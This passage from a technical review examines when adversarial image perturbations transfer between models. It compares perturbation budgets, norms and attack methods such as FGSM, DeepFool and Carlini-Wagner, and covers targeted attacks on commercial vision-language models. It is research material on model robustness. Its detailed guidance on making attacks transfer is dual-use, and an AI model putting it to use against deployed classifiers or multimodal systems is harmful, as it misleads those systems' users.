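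This can't happen with linear classifiers like those in the toy example, because each extra bit of length lowers the score by the same amount, so a picture that has crossed the boundary stays across. A deep network's boundary is curved, so a straight line can leave the region of the correct label, re-enter it and leave again. The gradient at the original picture also becomes a poor guide farther from that picture. Liu and colleagues saw this when they moved a picture in the direction opposite to the attack, which at first makes the true label more probable. The picture still left the region of the correct label much sooner than it did in a random direction. They attribute this to the gradient direction changing dramatically at larger distortions, so that continuing along the original line no longer raises the probability of the true label.

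They showed this on only one picture, so it isn't clear how common such reversals are. Since the averages still rise, the reversals must be rare or offset by gains on other pictures. But when a perturbation works on a particular picture, an attacker can't assume that a longer one in the same direction will work too.

### How much of the rise is damage to the picture?

An RMSD of 23 means a typical change of 9% of the full pixel range, which looks like heavy grain. The target network might mislabel such an image simply because the grain obscures what it shows. Those errors would have little to do with the source model, so it would be misleading to call them "transfer".

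Liu and colleagues added random values from a bell curve (Gaussian noise) to the same 100 photographs at eight noise levels. At each level, they made 100 noisy versions of each photograph and tested all five networks on the resulting 10,000 pictures. At one level, the average RMSD was 23.59, very close to that of the large adversarial perturbations, and the networks still labelled 67% to 86% of the pictures correctly.

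The next table compares error rates, in percent, under the noise and under the attack. Each rate for the attack is an average over the four other networks as sources.

| Target model | Attack, RMSD 1.2–1.6 | Attack, RMSD about 23 | Noise, RMSD 23.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.8 | 74.3 | 16.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 8.0 | 78.0 | 14.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 21.7 |
| VGG-16 | 7.5 | 80.0 | 26.4 |
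| GoogLeNet | 5.8 | 88.5 | 33.2 |

If the attack causes every error that noise of the same size would cause, then noise accounts for about a fifth of the rise on ResNet-101 and two fifths on GoogLeNet, and the direction of the perturbation accounts for the rest. Even with much stronger noise, at an RMSD of 36.5, the five networks still labelled 36% to 67% of the pictures correctly, which is better than they did on average against the attack at an RMSD of 23.

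Besides adding noise, an attack may damage a picture by laying a visible pattern over it. When Liu and colleagues built examples on VGG-16, "jigsaw puzzle" was the most common wrong label for four of the five networks, at 8% to 15%. For GoogLeNet, it was second to "prayer rug". Both objects have busy surfaces, and it is striking that they came up so often when there were 999 possible wrong labels. This suggests that some of the errors are sensible readings of a pattern a person could also see, though the label counts alone don't show how many.

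Some researchers now choose smaller budgets for this reason. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) studies transfer between purifiers, which are generative models that redraw a picture to remove a perturbation before classification. Its main results use a budget of 4/255 to reduce "distortion-driven overestimation". At 16/255, its attack succeeded in 100% of cases in every purifier setting when it only had to cause some error, so those results can't show which models share a weakness.

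### Chosen labels

Targeted transfer is a cleaner test, because damage to an image can make a network misclassify it but will hardly ever produce one particular wrong label out of a thousand. For each of the 100 photographs, Liu and colleagues picked a target label far in meaning from the true one. Gaussian noise never made any of the five networks give the target label.

They then ran the targeted version of the optimisation attack at two perturbation sizes, using 100 examples for each of 20 pairs of source and target models. At an RMSD of about 23, the source model gave every example the chosen label, but the target model did so in only 31 of 2,000 cases. At an RMSD of about 31, the target model did so in 30 of 2,000. No pair exceeded 5% at either size. The larger perturbation did not increase targeted transfer, although a similar increase in size would probably raise ordinary transfer.

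Both of these perturbations are large, so the experiment doesn't show what happens between small and medium sizes. But it does show that increasing the size isn't always enough. Enlarging a perturbation built on one network helps it make other networks misclassify an image. Making them give a particular wrong label is harder, and a larger perturbation doesn't achieve it if its direction suits only the source model. The target labels did transfer at about the same size when Liu and colleagues used four source models at once.

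### Budget sweeps from 2025 and 2026

More recently, researchers have studied models that process both images and text. Many of these models process images with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into square patches and computes how the patches relate to each other. Attackers usually build their examples on CLIP, a family of openly available models that represent images and captions as points in a shared space.

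In these targeted attacks, the attacker picks a second picture and alters the first until the CLIP models represent the two similarly. The attack succeeds if the target model then describes the altered picture as though it showed the contents of the second. Random damage to a picture can't easily cause this, so a rise in success with a larger perturbation budget is good evidence against the claim that smaller perturbations transfer better.

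In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five such attacks on five commercial models at budgets of 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. They used 100 pairs of pictures and had a language model judge whether the descriptions matched. M-Attack-V2 is their own attack, and M-Attack is its predecessor. Each cell gives the success rates in percent at budgets of 4, 8 and 16, in that order.

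| Target model | AttackVLM | SSA-CWA | AnyAttack | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2, 1, 2 | 4, 2, 11 | 0, 3, 28 | 4, 23, 40 | 13, 44, 68 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 7, 12 | 0, 5, 19 | 8, 18, 40 | 20, 51, 64 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 13 | 2, 7, 22 | 6, 12, 24 | 19, 49, 58 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 7, 26 | 1, 9, 49 | 24, 75, 95 | 57, 98, 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 10 | 1, 9, 34 | 9, 47, 88 | 20, 69, 94 |

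Four of the five attacks succeed far more often at a budget of 16 than at 4 on every model, except that SSA-CWA falls from 4% to 2% on GPT-6 Astra, a difference of two pictures. Moderate differences in this table mean little, since M-Attack-V2 reached 76% on GPT-6 Luna at a budget of 16 in another comparison in the same paper, against 58% here. The improvement from 4 to 16 is too large and too consistent to be explained by that kind of variation.

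AttackVLM succeeds in 0% to 3% of cases at every budget tested. Zhao and colleagues ran it on one CLIP model at a time, so it resembles the targeted attack that Liu and colleagues ran with a single source model, where a larger perturbation didn't help either. The number of source models can't be the whole explanation, because SGHA-Attack used three CLIP models at a budget of 16 and succeeded in only 2% to 4% of cases on GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A larger budget seems to help only when the perturbation's direction already has some of the intended effect on the target model.

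In other tests on commercial models, larger perturbations also transferred more often. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tried to make such models mistake one public figure for another. Their targeted success rate was near zero at a perturbation budget of 4 and much higher at 16. The paper that introduced M-Attack, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), reports that smaller perturbations are harder to see but transfer less.

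Zhao and colleagues note that their successful targeted perturbations tend to contain clearer shapes from the second picture. A larger budget leaves more room for such shapes, so part of the gain may come from drawing the second picture faintly into the first, where a careful viewer might also see it. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to sort altered pictures from unaltered ones, the participants spotted 27% of the altered pictures at a budget of 8 and 42% at 16. Doubling the budget made the attack easier to notice, but people still missed most of the altered pictures.

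The pattern also holds for models that match photographs with captions. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) builds adversarial examples on one such model, ALBEF, and tests them on a version of CLIP that uses a vision transformer. In searches for the caption that matches a photograph, an attack succeeds if the right caption no longer comes first. Doubling the perturbation limit for the photograph from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the success rate of an attack called DRA from 44.8% to 57.1%, and that of SimVLA, the paper's own attack, from 63.3% to 72.2%. In searches for the photograph that matches a caption, the rates rose by about eight and seven points, respectively.

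SimVLA at 8/255 did better than DRA at 16/255, so the choice of attack mattered more than doubling the budget. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) makes a similar comparison with a ResNet-50 source and budgets from 4/255 to 14/255. Its baseline is MI-FGSM, an iterative attack in which each step keeps some of the momentum of earlier ones. At budgets of 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, the improved version beat the baseline even when the baseline's budget was 2/255 larger. A smaller perturbation can therefore transfer better than a larger one if its direction is better, but shrinking a perturbation without changing its direction doesn't improve transfer.

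*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) appears to disagree. Curl and colleagues attacked seven networks on four collections of medical images, with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Across this range, transfer success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks, the older type that includes the ResNets, and between 91.4% and 92.8% for vision transformers. They conclude that perturbation size and attack success are largely separate.

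Another possible explanation is that the networks were mostly guessing, which would leave a larger perturbation few correct answers to change. Curl and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, didn't train them further on the medical images, and counted every wrong label after the attack as a success. Three of the collections have five, seven and nine possible labels. A network that picked labels at random would be wrong 80%, 86% and 89% of the time without any attack, which is close to the success rates they report. A fair test would train the networks on the medical labels first and keep only the images that both source and target classify correctly.

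## Do minimum-distance attacks transfer worse than gradient-sign attacks?

At the sizes attackers usually use, minimum-distance attacks transfer worse than gradient-sign attacks. Much of the difference comes from perturbation size, and whether the attack method also matters depends on the norm used to measure size. When researchers matched perturbations by L2 norm, FGSM no longer transferred better than attacks that don't take the sign of the gradient, but it mostly kept its advantage when they matched them by L-infinity norm.

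By 2019 the ranking was common knowledge. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) summarises it: the basic iterative method is much stronger than FGSM against its source model but transfers worse, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is also weak against models the attacker can't see inside.

### Attacks at their usual sizes

Minimum-distance attacks such as DeepFool usually make much smaller perturbations than gradient-sign attacks. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) recorded how far several attacks had moved one sample photograph when they first fooled the source network. In L2 norm, an iterative gradient attack had moved it about twelve times as far as DeepFool had.

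Mao, Fu and colleagues ran a large comparison at such sizes in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022). They built adversarial examples on their own networks, mostly ResNets, and submitted them to four commercial image-recognition services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They made 36,000 examples from 200 photographs in ten ImageNet classes by combining nine attacks with different source networks and training methods.

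Three of the attacks minimise distance: L-BFGS, DeepFool, and Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0. Five limit the L-infinity perturbation to 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 steps out of 255, which leaves faintly visible noise. The ninth, UAP, adds up DeepFool perturbations from many pictures into one that works on most of them.

Each service has its own vocabulary and returns several labels with confidence scores, so Mao and colleagues listed the labels that fit each of their ten classes and ignored any label below a confidence threshold. They counted an example as misclassified if none of the remaining labels fitted the true class, and as matched if at least one fitted the wrong class the source network had predicted. A service can return labels for both classes, so an example can be matched without being misclassified.

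A regression then separated the effect of the attack from the effects of the service and the source network. The table gives each attack's difference from UAP, in percentage points, for examples built on ResNets.

| Attack | Type | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step towards the least likely label | Fixed budget | +7.8 | −1.0 |
| FGSM | Fixed budget | +7.3 | +2.1 |
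| Basic iterative | Fixed budget | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| Iterative least-likely-label | Fixed budget | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| FGSM after a random step | Fixed budget | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | Minimum distance | −4.7 | −2.6 |
| L-BFGS | Minimum distance | −4.8 | −2.5 |
| DeepFool | Minimum distance | −5.0 | +1.5 |

All three minimum-distance attacks had lower misclassification rates than every fixed-budget attack. The 12-point gap between FGSM and DeepFool is large, since the average misclassification rate over all attacks was 23% on Google, 19% on Baidu, 7% on AWS and 6% on Aliyun. The gap was 22 points with VGG networks as the source. FGSM also came first in a second task, in which the services classified faces as men's or women's.

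When the attacks are ranked by matching rate, DeepFool moves from last place into the top group, where the regression shows no clear difference between it and FGSM. DeepFool pushes a picture toward the nearest wrong label, which probably fits the picture fairly well, so a service might list that label alongside the true one, perhaps even for the unaltered picture. In this experiment, L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner aimed at a label chosen in advance, and their matching rates stayed low. A minimum-distance attack can therefore look as good as FGSM or much worse, depending on whether success means the right label disappears or a particular wrong one appears.

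Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, found a similar order among 18 networks trained on ImageNet. They tested all 306 ordered pairs of source and target on photographs from a common set of 1,000, excluding those the source network already mislabelled. When any wrong label counted as a success, FGSM transferred best, followed by its iterative version, then the elastic-net attack (EAD), and finally Carlini-Wagner. EAD is the Carlini-Wagner attack with an added penalty on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, which concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels.

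Su and colleagues calculated transfer rates as a share of all the examples built on a source network, including those that had failed to fool it. This puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it fails on the source more often than the other attacks, yet it still transferred best. But the attacks used perturbations of very different sizes. In the transfer tests, the iterative attack had budgets of 0.1 to 0.3 of the full pixel range, although a budget below 0.04 was typically enough to fool AlexNet, the most robust of the 18 networks. Carlini-Wagner and EAD kept their perturbations as small as their confidence parameter allowed. Raising that parameter improved their transfer rates, but their examples still transferred much less often than FGSM's.

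### The shortest successful step in three directions

Rozsa and colleagues removed one of these differences by stopping every attack as soon as it succeeded. They used eight ImageNet networks: a version of AlexNet, two VGG networks, two versions of GoogLeNet and three ResNets. They also used 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet class, that all eight networks labelled correctly.

Each of three attacks changed a photograph by the shortest step in a chosen direction that fooled the source network. The first used the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM, and the second used the raw gradient. The third, called "hot/cold", used a direction that lowers the score of the correct class and raises the score of its closest rival. Each attack therefore minimises distance only along one line, so a shorter perturbation may exist in another direction.

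Gradient-sign examples transferred best. Between VGG-16 and VGG-19, 29.0% of them transferred one way and 27.6% the other. The rates were 14.2% and 12.9% between the two GoogLeNets, and 12.1% from ResNet-101 to ResNet-50. Neither of the other two perturbation types reached 10% for any pair of networks. Their highest rate, 9.99%, came from hot/cold examples built on ResNet-152, the most accurate network, and tested on AlexNet, the least accurate.

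The sign steps also had clearly smaller L-infinity norms than the others, so by that norm the smaller perturbations seem to transfer better. The L2 norm suggests the opposite. If pixel values are whole numbers, a sign step has to change nearly all 150,528 of them by at least 1, so its L2 norm is at least about 388. For one photograph of a tiger shark, Rozsa and colleagues report that the raw-gradient steps that fooled four of the networks had L2 norms ranging from 16 on VGG-16 to 166 on ResNet-152, all less than half the minimum for a sign step.

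Pictures altered along the raw gradient or the hot/cold direction also scored about as close to the originals as those altered by sign steps, or closer, on a measure of visible similarity. Rozsa and colleagues note that some of their shortest successful steps were plainly visible, and that such noisy pictures are certain to transfer more often. Their experiment shows that sign steps can transfer better even when every attack stops early, but it doesn't separate the effect of a sign step's direction from the effect of its length.

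### Matching the L-infinity budget

Kurakin and colleagues tested three attacks with the same L-infinity budget of 16 out of 255. They transferred adversarial examples between four networks: two copies of Inception v3, a third with a different activation function, and the larger Inception v4. Across the twelve source-target pairs, the transfer rate was 47% to 59% for FGSM, 30% to 46% for the basic iterative attack, and 9% to 15% for the iterative attack that targets the least likely label.

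The next table shows the results in percent, averaged over the pairs. In the last row, a prediction counts as an error only when the true label is not among the target's five most probable labels.

| Measure | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source error rate | 66 | 76 | 99 |
| Transfer rate | 54 | 39 | 12 |
| Target error rate | 51 | 46 | 31 |
| Target error rate, top five labels | 26 | 17 | 11 |

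FGSM's transfer rate is 15 points higher than the basic iterative attack's, but its target error rate is only 5 points higher. When the first Inception v3 is the source and the second is the target, the transfer rate is 56% for FGSM and 46% for the basic iterative attack, but the target error rates are 52% and 51%.

The gap shrinks because the transfer rate counts only the examples that fooled the source model. Suppose the source model labels 100 pictures correctly, and is easy to fool on 60 of them and hard to fool on the other 40. FGSM fools it on the 60 easy pictures, and 36 of those examples transfer, a rate of 60%. An iterative attack fools it on all 100. The same 36 easy pictures transfer, along with 4 of the hard ones, so the rate is only 40% even though this attack produced more examples that transfer.

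Something like this happened between the twin networks. FGSM fooled the source network on about 430 of the 1,000 photographs, and the basic iterative attack fooled it on about 560, not counting photographs the network mislabels without an attack. Multiplying these counts by the transfer rates gives about 240 transferred examples for FGSM and about 260 for the iterative attack. Averaged over all twelve pairs, FGSM is still slightly ahead, with about 240 against 210. A fairer comparison would use only the photographs on which both attacks fooled the source.

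This effect explains only part of FGSM's lead. The last row of the table covers every picture, whether or not the attack fooled the source. The true label fell outside the target's top five for 26% of pictures altered by FGSM, 17% of those altered by the basic iterative attack, and about 6% of unaltered ones. At an equal L-infinity budget, FGSM therefore has an advantage, but a smaller one than the transfer rates suggest.

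The iterative least-likely-label attack transfers badly by every measure, although it fools its source network almost every time. The repeated steps seem to be the cause, rather than the unlikely label it targets. In tests on commercial services by Mao and colleagues, a single sign step towards the least likely label transferred as well as FGSM, and its misclassification rate was 7.6 points higher than the iterative version's. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that iterative attacks overfit to the source network.

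Petrov and Hospedales also compared attacks at equal L-infinity norms but got a different result. They chose 496 photographs that five networks (VGG-16, VGG-19 and three Inception networks) all labelled correctly with at least 98% confidence. They preferred photographs far from the decision boundaries because random changes to these would seldom fool a network. They then let each attack make large changes, clipped every pixel change to a common limit, and rounded the pixel values to whole numbers.

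The table gives the average error rate across the networks, in percent, using the best source network for each attack. The averages include the source itself, so they are higher than the averages over the other networks alone.

| Largest change to any pixel value | FGSM | Basic iterative | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49 | 48 | 48 |
| 20 | 63 | 70 | 62 |
| 30 | 71 | 81 | 71 |
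| 40 | 77 | 86 | 77 |
| 50 | 83 | 88 | 81 |
| 70 | 90 | 89 | 88 |

Here the basic iterative attack beats FGSM by 7 to 10 points at limits from 20 to 40, possibly because Petrov and Hospedales cut the perturbations back to the limit only after the attack had run. The attack took 100 steps of size 1, so many pixels had probably changed by well over 20 or 30 before the cut. Nearly every pixel's change would then be as large as the limit allows, as in FGSM, and the iterative perturbation would no longer be shorter in L2 norm. Kurakin and colleagues instead applied the limit from the first step, which usually leaves the iterative perturbation shorter than FGSM's.

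The Carlini-Wagner attack stayed within two points of FGSM throughout, but a κ of 50 and a very high learning rate had made its perturbations far larger than necessary. The result therefore doesn't show that minimum-distance attacks transfer well. It suggests that the attack has transferred poorly elsewhere more because its perturbations were small than because of their direction.

### Matching the L2 norm

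Liu and colleagues compared three attacks at an average RMSD of about 23, using the same five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs as in their tests of perturbation size. For pictures of one size, equal RMSD means equal L2 norm. The attacks were FGSM, the fast gradient method, which follows the raw gradient, and their optimisation attack. Averaged over the 20 pairs of source and target, the error rates in percent were:

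| Attack | Source error rate | Target error rate | Target error rate, top five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 97 | 82 | 64 |
| Optimisation | 100 | 80 | 58 |
| FGSM | 93 | 74 | 51 |

FGSM transferred less well than the optimisation attack in all 20 pairs, and less well than the fast gradient method in 19, with a tie in the other. Each pair used only 100 images, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be chance.

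The comparison between FGSM and the fast gradient method matters most, because Rozsa and colleagues tested the same two directions and found the opposite order. Their sign steps were longer in L2 norm, which probably explains why they transferred better, since the advantage disappears when the lengths are equal. That also weakens the theory that redundant changes to unimportant pixels help an example to transfer. Such changes may help when they are added to the useful ones, but at a fixed L2 norm they have to replace useful changes.

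The comparison also depends on whether we count examples that failed to fool the source. The target error rates in the table include them, and FGSM failed on up to 13% of the pictures. Counting only the examples that fooled the source would raise FGSM's average to at most about 80%, level with the optimisation attack. The fast gradient method would still be ahead, at 82% or more.

Since the optimisation attack had no distance penalty, none of the three attacks searched for the smallest perturbation. The experiment is evidence that taking the sign gives no advantage at equal L2 norm, but it did not directly test the directions that DeepFool or L-BFGS would find.

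*Perturbation Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in the Spatial Domain*, a poster by Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, does include minimum-distance attacks. It gives transfer rates in percent for 1,000 low-confidence examples per attack, generated on ResNet-50 and tested on three other networks.

| Attack | Average perturbation | to AlexNet | to VGG-16 | to ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 5.7% | 51 | 38 | 25 |
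| Iterative sign | 6.1% | 35 | 20 | 12 |
| L-BFGS | 5.7% | 32 | 20 | 9 |

Carlini-Wagner transferred best to every target. It transferred to ResNet-152 about twice as often as the iterative sign attack did, with a slightly smaller perturbation, which fits the method claim. However, L-BFGS also minimises distance, and it transferred no better than the sign attack with perturbations of the same size. Something other than minimising distance must therefore explain Carlini-Wagner's success. The poster gives perturbation sizes only as percentages, without naming the norm.

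One candidate is the loss function. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, analysed how the loss steers each attack. L-BFGS and the iterative sign attack usually minimise the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gives to the attacker's chosen label *c*. In terms of the logits *Z*, its gradient is

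$$\nabla J=\sum_{m\neq c}p_m\,(\nabla Z_m-\nabla Z_c)$$

At the start, the original label has nearly all the probability, so the gradient is almost exactly the original label's logit gradient minus the chosen label's. A step against it lowers the original label's logit and raises the chosen label's. As the chosen label gains probability, the weights in the sum shrink. Once it has 99%, they add up to 0.01, and the gradient is very small. The Carlini-Wagner loss uses the logits directly, so its gradient doesn't shrink in this way before the chosen label's logit leads the others by κ.

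Taking the sign of the gradient keeps the steps from shrinking until the gradient is too small for the computer to represent. But it changes every pixel value by the same amount, even those that matter little. When Ozbulak and colleagues held the total perturbation equal across attacks, the iterative sign attack needed more iterations than the others to produce an adversarial example.

That experiment measured speed rather than transfer. The loss may not explain the poster's result either, because the poster's examples had low confidence, where the cross-entropy gradient hasn't shrunk much. The poster points instead to the location of the perturbations, reporting that examples transferred more often when the changes were concentrated on the main object in the picture.

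*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) provides a further case in favour. Sharma and Chen attacked an MNIST network that had been trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. They built targeted examples from 1,000 test digits, using three undefended networks at once. The table compares EAD and Carlini-Wagner with the basic iterative attack and with PGD, the same attack from a random starting point. The norms are for pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 and cover only the successful examples.

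| Attack | Targeted success rate | Average L2 norm | Average L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.5% | 8.9 | 0.60 |
| Basic iterative | 75.1% | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 10 | 1.1% | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 30 | 69.4% | 4.9 | 0.87 |
| EAD, κ = 10 | 27.4% | 3.2 | 0.88 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 85.8% | 5.2 | 1.00 |

With κ = 30, EAD succeeded more often than either sign-based attack, although its perturbations were 30% smaller in L2 norm than the basic iterative attack's and 42% smaller than PGD's. Sharma and Chen had tuned the sign-based attacks' budgets for the highest success rate. When any wrong label counted as a success, the sign-based attacks succeeded almost every time, but with L2 norms above 10, while EAD succeeded 94.5% of the time with an L2 norm of 4.2.

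EAD's perturbations had the largest L-infinity norm in the table because they typically turned at least one pixel from black to white or the reverse. They were also larger than needed to fool the source networks. Carlini-Wagner's perturbations with κ = 10 were closer to the minimum needed, and almost none of its examples transferred.

The choice of target also favoured EAD. The defended network had been trained on PGD examples with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, so it had learned to withstand the kind of perturbation that sign-based attacks produce. *EAD* (2017) reports a similar pattern with another defended MNIST network, to which iterative gradient attacks transferred poorly. EAD transferred far worse than FGSM on the undefended ImageNet networks that Su and colleagues tested, but they did not match the perturbation sizes.

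### Why the norm decides the verdict

For any perturbation δ of *N* pixel values,

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt N\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

and the two sides are equal only if every pixel value changes by the same amount. A sign step does exactly that. Among all perturbations with a given L-infinity norm, it therefore has the largest possible L2 norm. Among all perturbations with a given L2 norm, it has the smallest possible L-infinity norm.

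Matching attacks by L-infinity norm lets FGSM make the largest perturbation in L2 norm. Suppose the limit is 16, and an iterative attack changes half the pixel values by 16 and the other half by only 4. The iterative attack's root-mean-square deviation is 11.7, while FGSM's is 16. Matching by L2 norm removes this advantage, but it lets other attacks change some pixel values much more than FGSM does.

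Mao and colleagues found that transfer depends much more on a perturbation's L2 norm than on its L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any pixel. In their tests on commercial services, the correlation with the misclassification rate was above 0.8 for the L2 norm and at most 0.41 for the L-infinity norm. This suggests that it is fairer to compare attacks at equal L2 norm than at equal L-infinity norm.

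Even that weaker correlation seems to come from the L2 norm, because perturbations that are large in one norm tend to be large in the other (correlation 0.51). When Mao and colleagues removed the part of the L-infinity norm that the L2 norm predicts, the remainder had a correlation of only −0.04 to −0.07 with the misclassification rate.

The attacks behind these correlations differ in more than perturbation size. FGSM produces perturbations with a large L2 norm and takes only one step, while DeepFool produces smaller ones and stops at the decision boundary. To test the effect of the norm more directly, Mao and colleagues changed every pixel value by 0.1, up or down at random, without using a gradient. This gives the perturbation the largest L2 norm that an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows. They drew new random signs until the image fooled the source network or they had made 1,000 attempts.

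Google's service misclassified 39.1% of these pictures, Baidu's 36.7%, Aliyun's 25.4% and AWS's 16.5%. The regression implies rates of only about 31%, 27%, 14% and 15% for FGSM on ordinary ResNet sources. Mao and colleagues conclude that a large L2 norm can produce high transferability without any gradient.

A simpler explanation is that noise of this strength makes pictures hard to recognise. The random signs have an RMSD of 25.5 on a 0 to 255 scale, and Gaussian noise of about that size caused similar error rates in the networks Liu and colleagues tested. Redrawing the signs until the source network failed may also have selected the most damaging noise patterns. The test shows that a large L2 norm causes errors, but not that those errors involve a weakness shared by the source and the target. Damage of this kind may explain some of FGSM's lead on the commercial services, where it had the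 same budget of 0.1.

A better test would scale up each L-BFGS or DeepFool perturbation to the L2 norm of an FGSM perturbation for the same image, then compare both with random noise of that norm. Szegedy and colleagues scaled up L-BFGS perturbations on MNIST in 2013, a year before FGSM existed, so they could not compare the two.

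## Why would an example that barely fools one model fail on another?

A minimum-distance attack stops as soon as the image crosses the source model's decision boundary. If the target model's boundary is even slightly further away in that direction, the example fails on the target. Whether a perturbation crosses the target's boundary depends on its size and on how well its direction suits the target. On real networks, the shortest perturbation often relies on a quirk of the source model, which makes transfer even less likely.

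### Size and alignment in a linear model

A linear target model has a flat decision boundary. The shortest way to it runs along the boundary's normal, the line perpendicular to it, and a perturbation in any other direction spends part of its length moving sideways. Let *c* be the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the normal. A perturbation of size ε then brings the picture closer to the boundary by ε*c*, so it fools the target when

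$$\varepsilon c\ge m$$

where *m* is the target's margin. If *c* is 1, the perturbation heads straight for the boundary. If *c* is 0, it runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it, however long it is. Here are four perturbations of a picture whose margin is 1:

| Size ε | Cosine *c* | Progress ε*c* | Reaches the target's boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes, just |
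| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | No |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | Yes |

Doubling the first perturbation makes it transfer. But the perturbation of size 1.2 also transfers, while the one of size 1.8 doesn't, because the shorter one points more directly at the boundary. Better alignment can make up for smaller size, so a better attack with a small budget can transfer better than a worse one with a large budget.

Now suppose the source model is linear too. A minimum-distance attack on it produces a perturbation exactly as long as the source's margin, so the example transfers only if the source's margin times *c* is at least the target's margin. If the two margins are equal, *c* has to be 1, so the boundaries must be parallel. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) uses the same reasoning to design a defence: a minimum-norm attack leaves the picture on the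 source's boundary, and the picture is also on the target's boundary only if the two boundaries are similar.

DeepFool lengthens its perturbations by 2%, which relaxes the condition very little. With equal margins, *c* must still be at least 0.98, which means an angle of at most about 11 degrees. The two toy classifiers from earlier, with weights (3, 4) and (4, 3), have a cosine of 0.96 and margins of 2. DeepFool's perturbation for the first classifier would have a length of 2.04, but it would need a length of 2.08 to fool the second.

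In practice the margins differ from picture to picture, and a minimum-distance example can transfer when the target model's margin is smaller than the source model's. If the two models are equally robust, the target's margin is smaller for only about half the pictures. Minimum-distance examples would therefore transfer between two such linear models at most about half the time, even if their boundaries were almost parallel.

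Demontis and colleagues derived a similar rule for models in general, using gradients in place of flat boundaries. If an attacker takes a step of L2 norm ε along the source model's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,c\,\|\nabla\ell\|_2$$

where *c* is now the cosine between the two models' gradients, which they call gradient alignment, and the last factor is the length of the target's own gradient. The steeper the target's loss, the less an attacker has to change the picture. The approximation holds for small perturbations, or for larger ones if the target is close to linear.

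A target with very small margins is easy to fool even with a poorly aligned perturbation. Demontis and colleagues found an extreme case in random forests, which classify a picture through many series of yes-or-no checks on single pixel values. One forest that told 8s from 9s checked whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack built on another model raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, and the forest's answer changed.

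### The gap between two models' boundaries

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured how far apart the boundaries of real models are. They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on MNIST digits, and again on DREBIN, a collection of malicious and harmless Android apps. From each test input, they moved in a straight line until the source model changed its label, then compared that distance with the distance at which a second model changed its label.

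The comparison covered three directions: along the source model's gradient, towards the nearest test input with a different label, and towards a random point that the source labels differently. For most pairs of models and all three directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the source's boundary. The boundaries are therefore close in general, not only in the direction an attacker would use. For example, when the source was logistic regression, its boundary was about 4 away in L2 norm in the direction of the nearest digit with another label, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 of it.

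For two neural networks on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average distance to the source's boundary along the gradient was 1.64, and the average gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. An attacker who goes about 20% further than needed to fool the source would therefore reach the target's boundary on a typical digit. In the linear example with equal margins, a 20% increase corresponds to a cosine of 0.84. This conversion is rough because the average gap includes digits for which the target's boundary is nearer.

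These distances are consistent with the first transfer experiments. A norm of 1.64 on a digit is an RMSD of 0.059, almost the size at which Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS perturbations mostly failed to fool another network. Enlarging those perturbations to an RMSD of 0.1 (a norm of 2.8) greatly increased transfer. But the transfer rate stayed below 30% for two of the six pairs of networks, so the gap must have been much larger for some networks than for others.

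Tramèr and colleagues also tested a target trained on adversarial examples as a defence. The gap grew from 0.32 to 0.63, so a perturbation needed a norm of about 2.27 to reach both boundaries. The attack used a norm of 5 and still transferred easily, but a minimum-distance attack would have failed to reach the target's boundary more often than before. The support vector machine was an exception, with much larger gaps to the other models' boundaries along its gradient. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to training it with a separate classifier for each digit.

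### How many directions two models share

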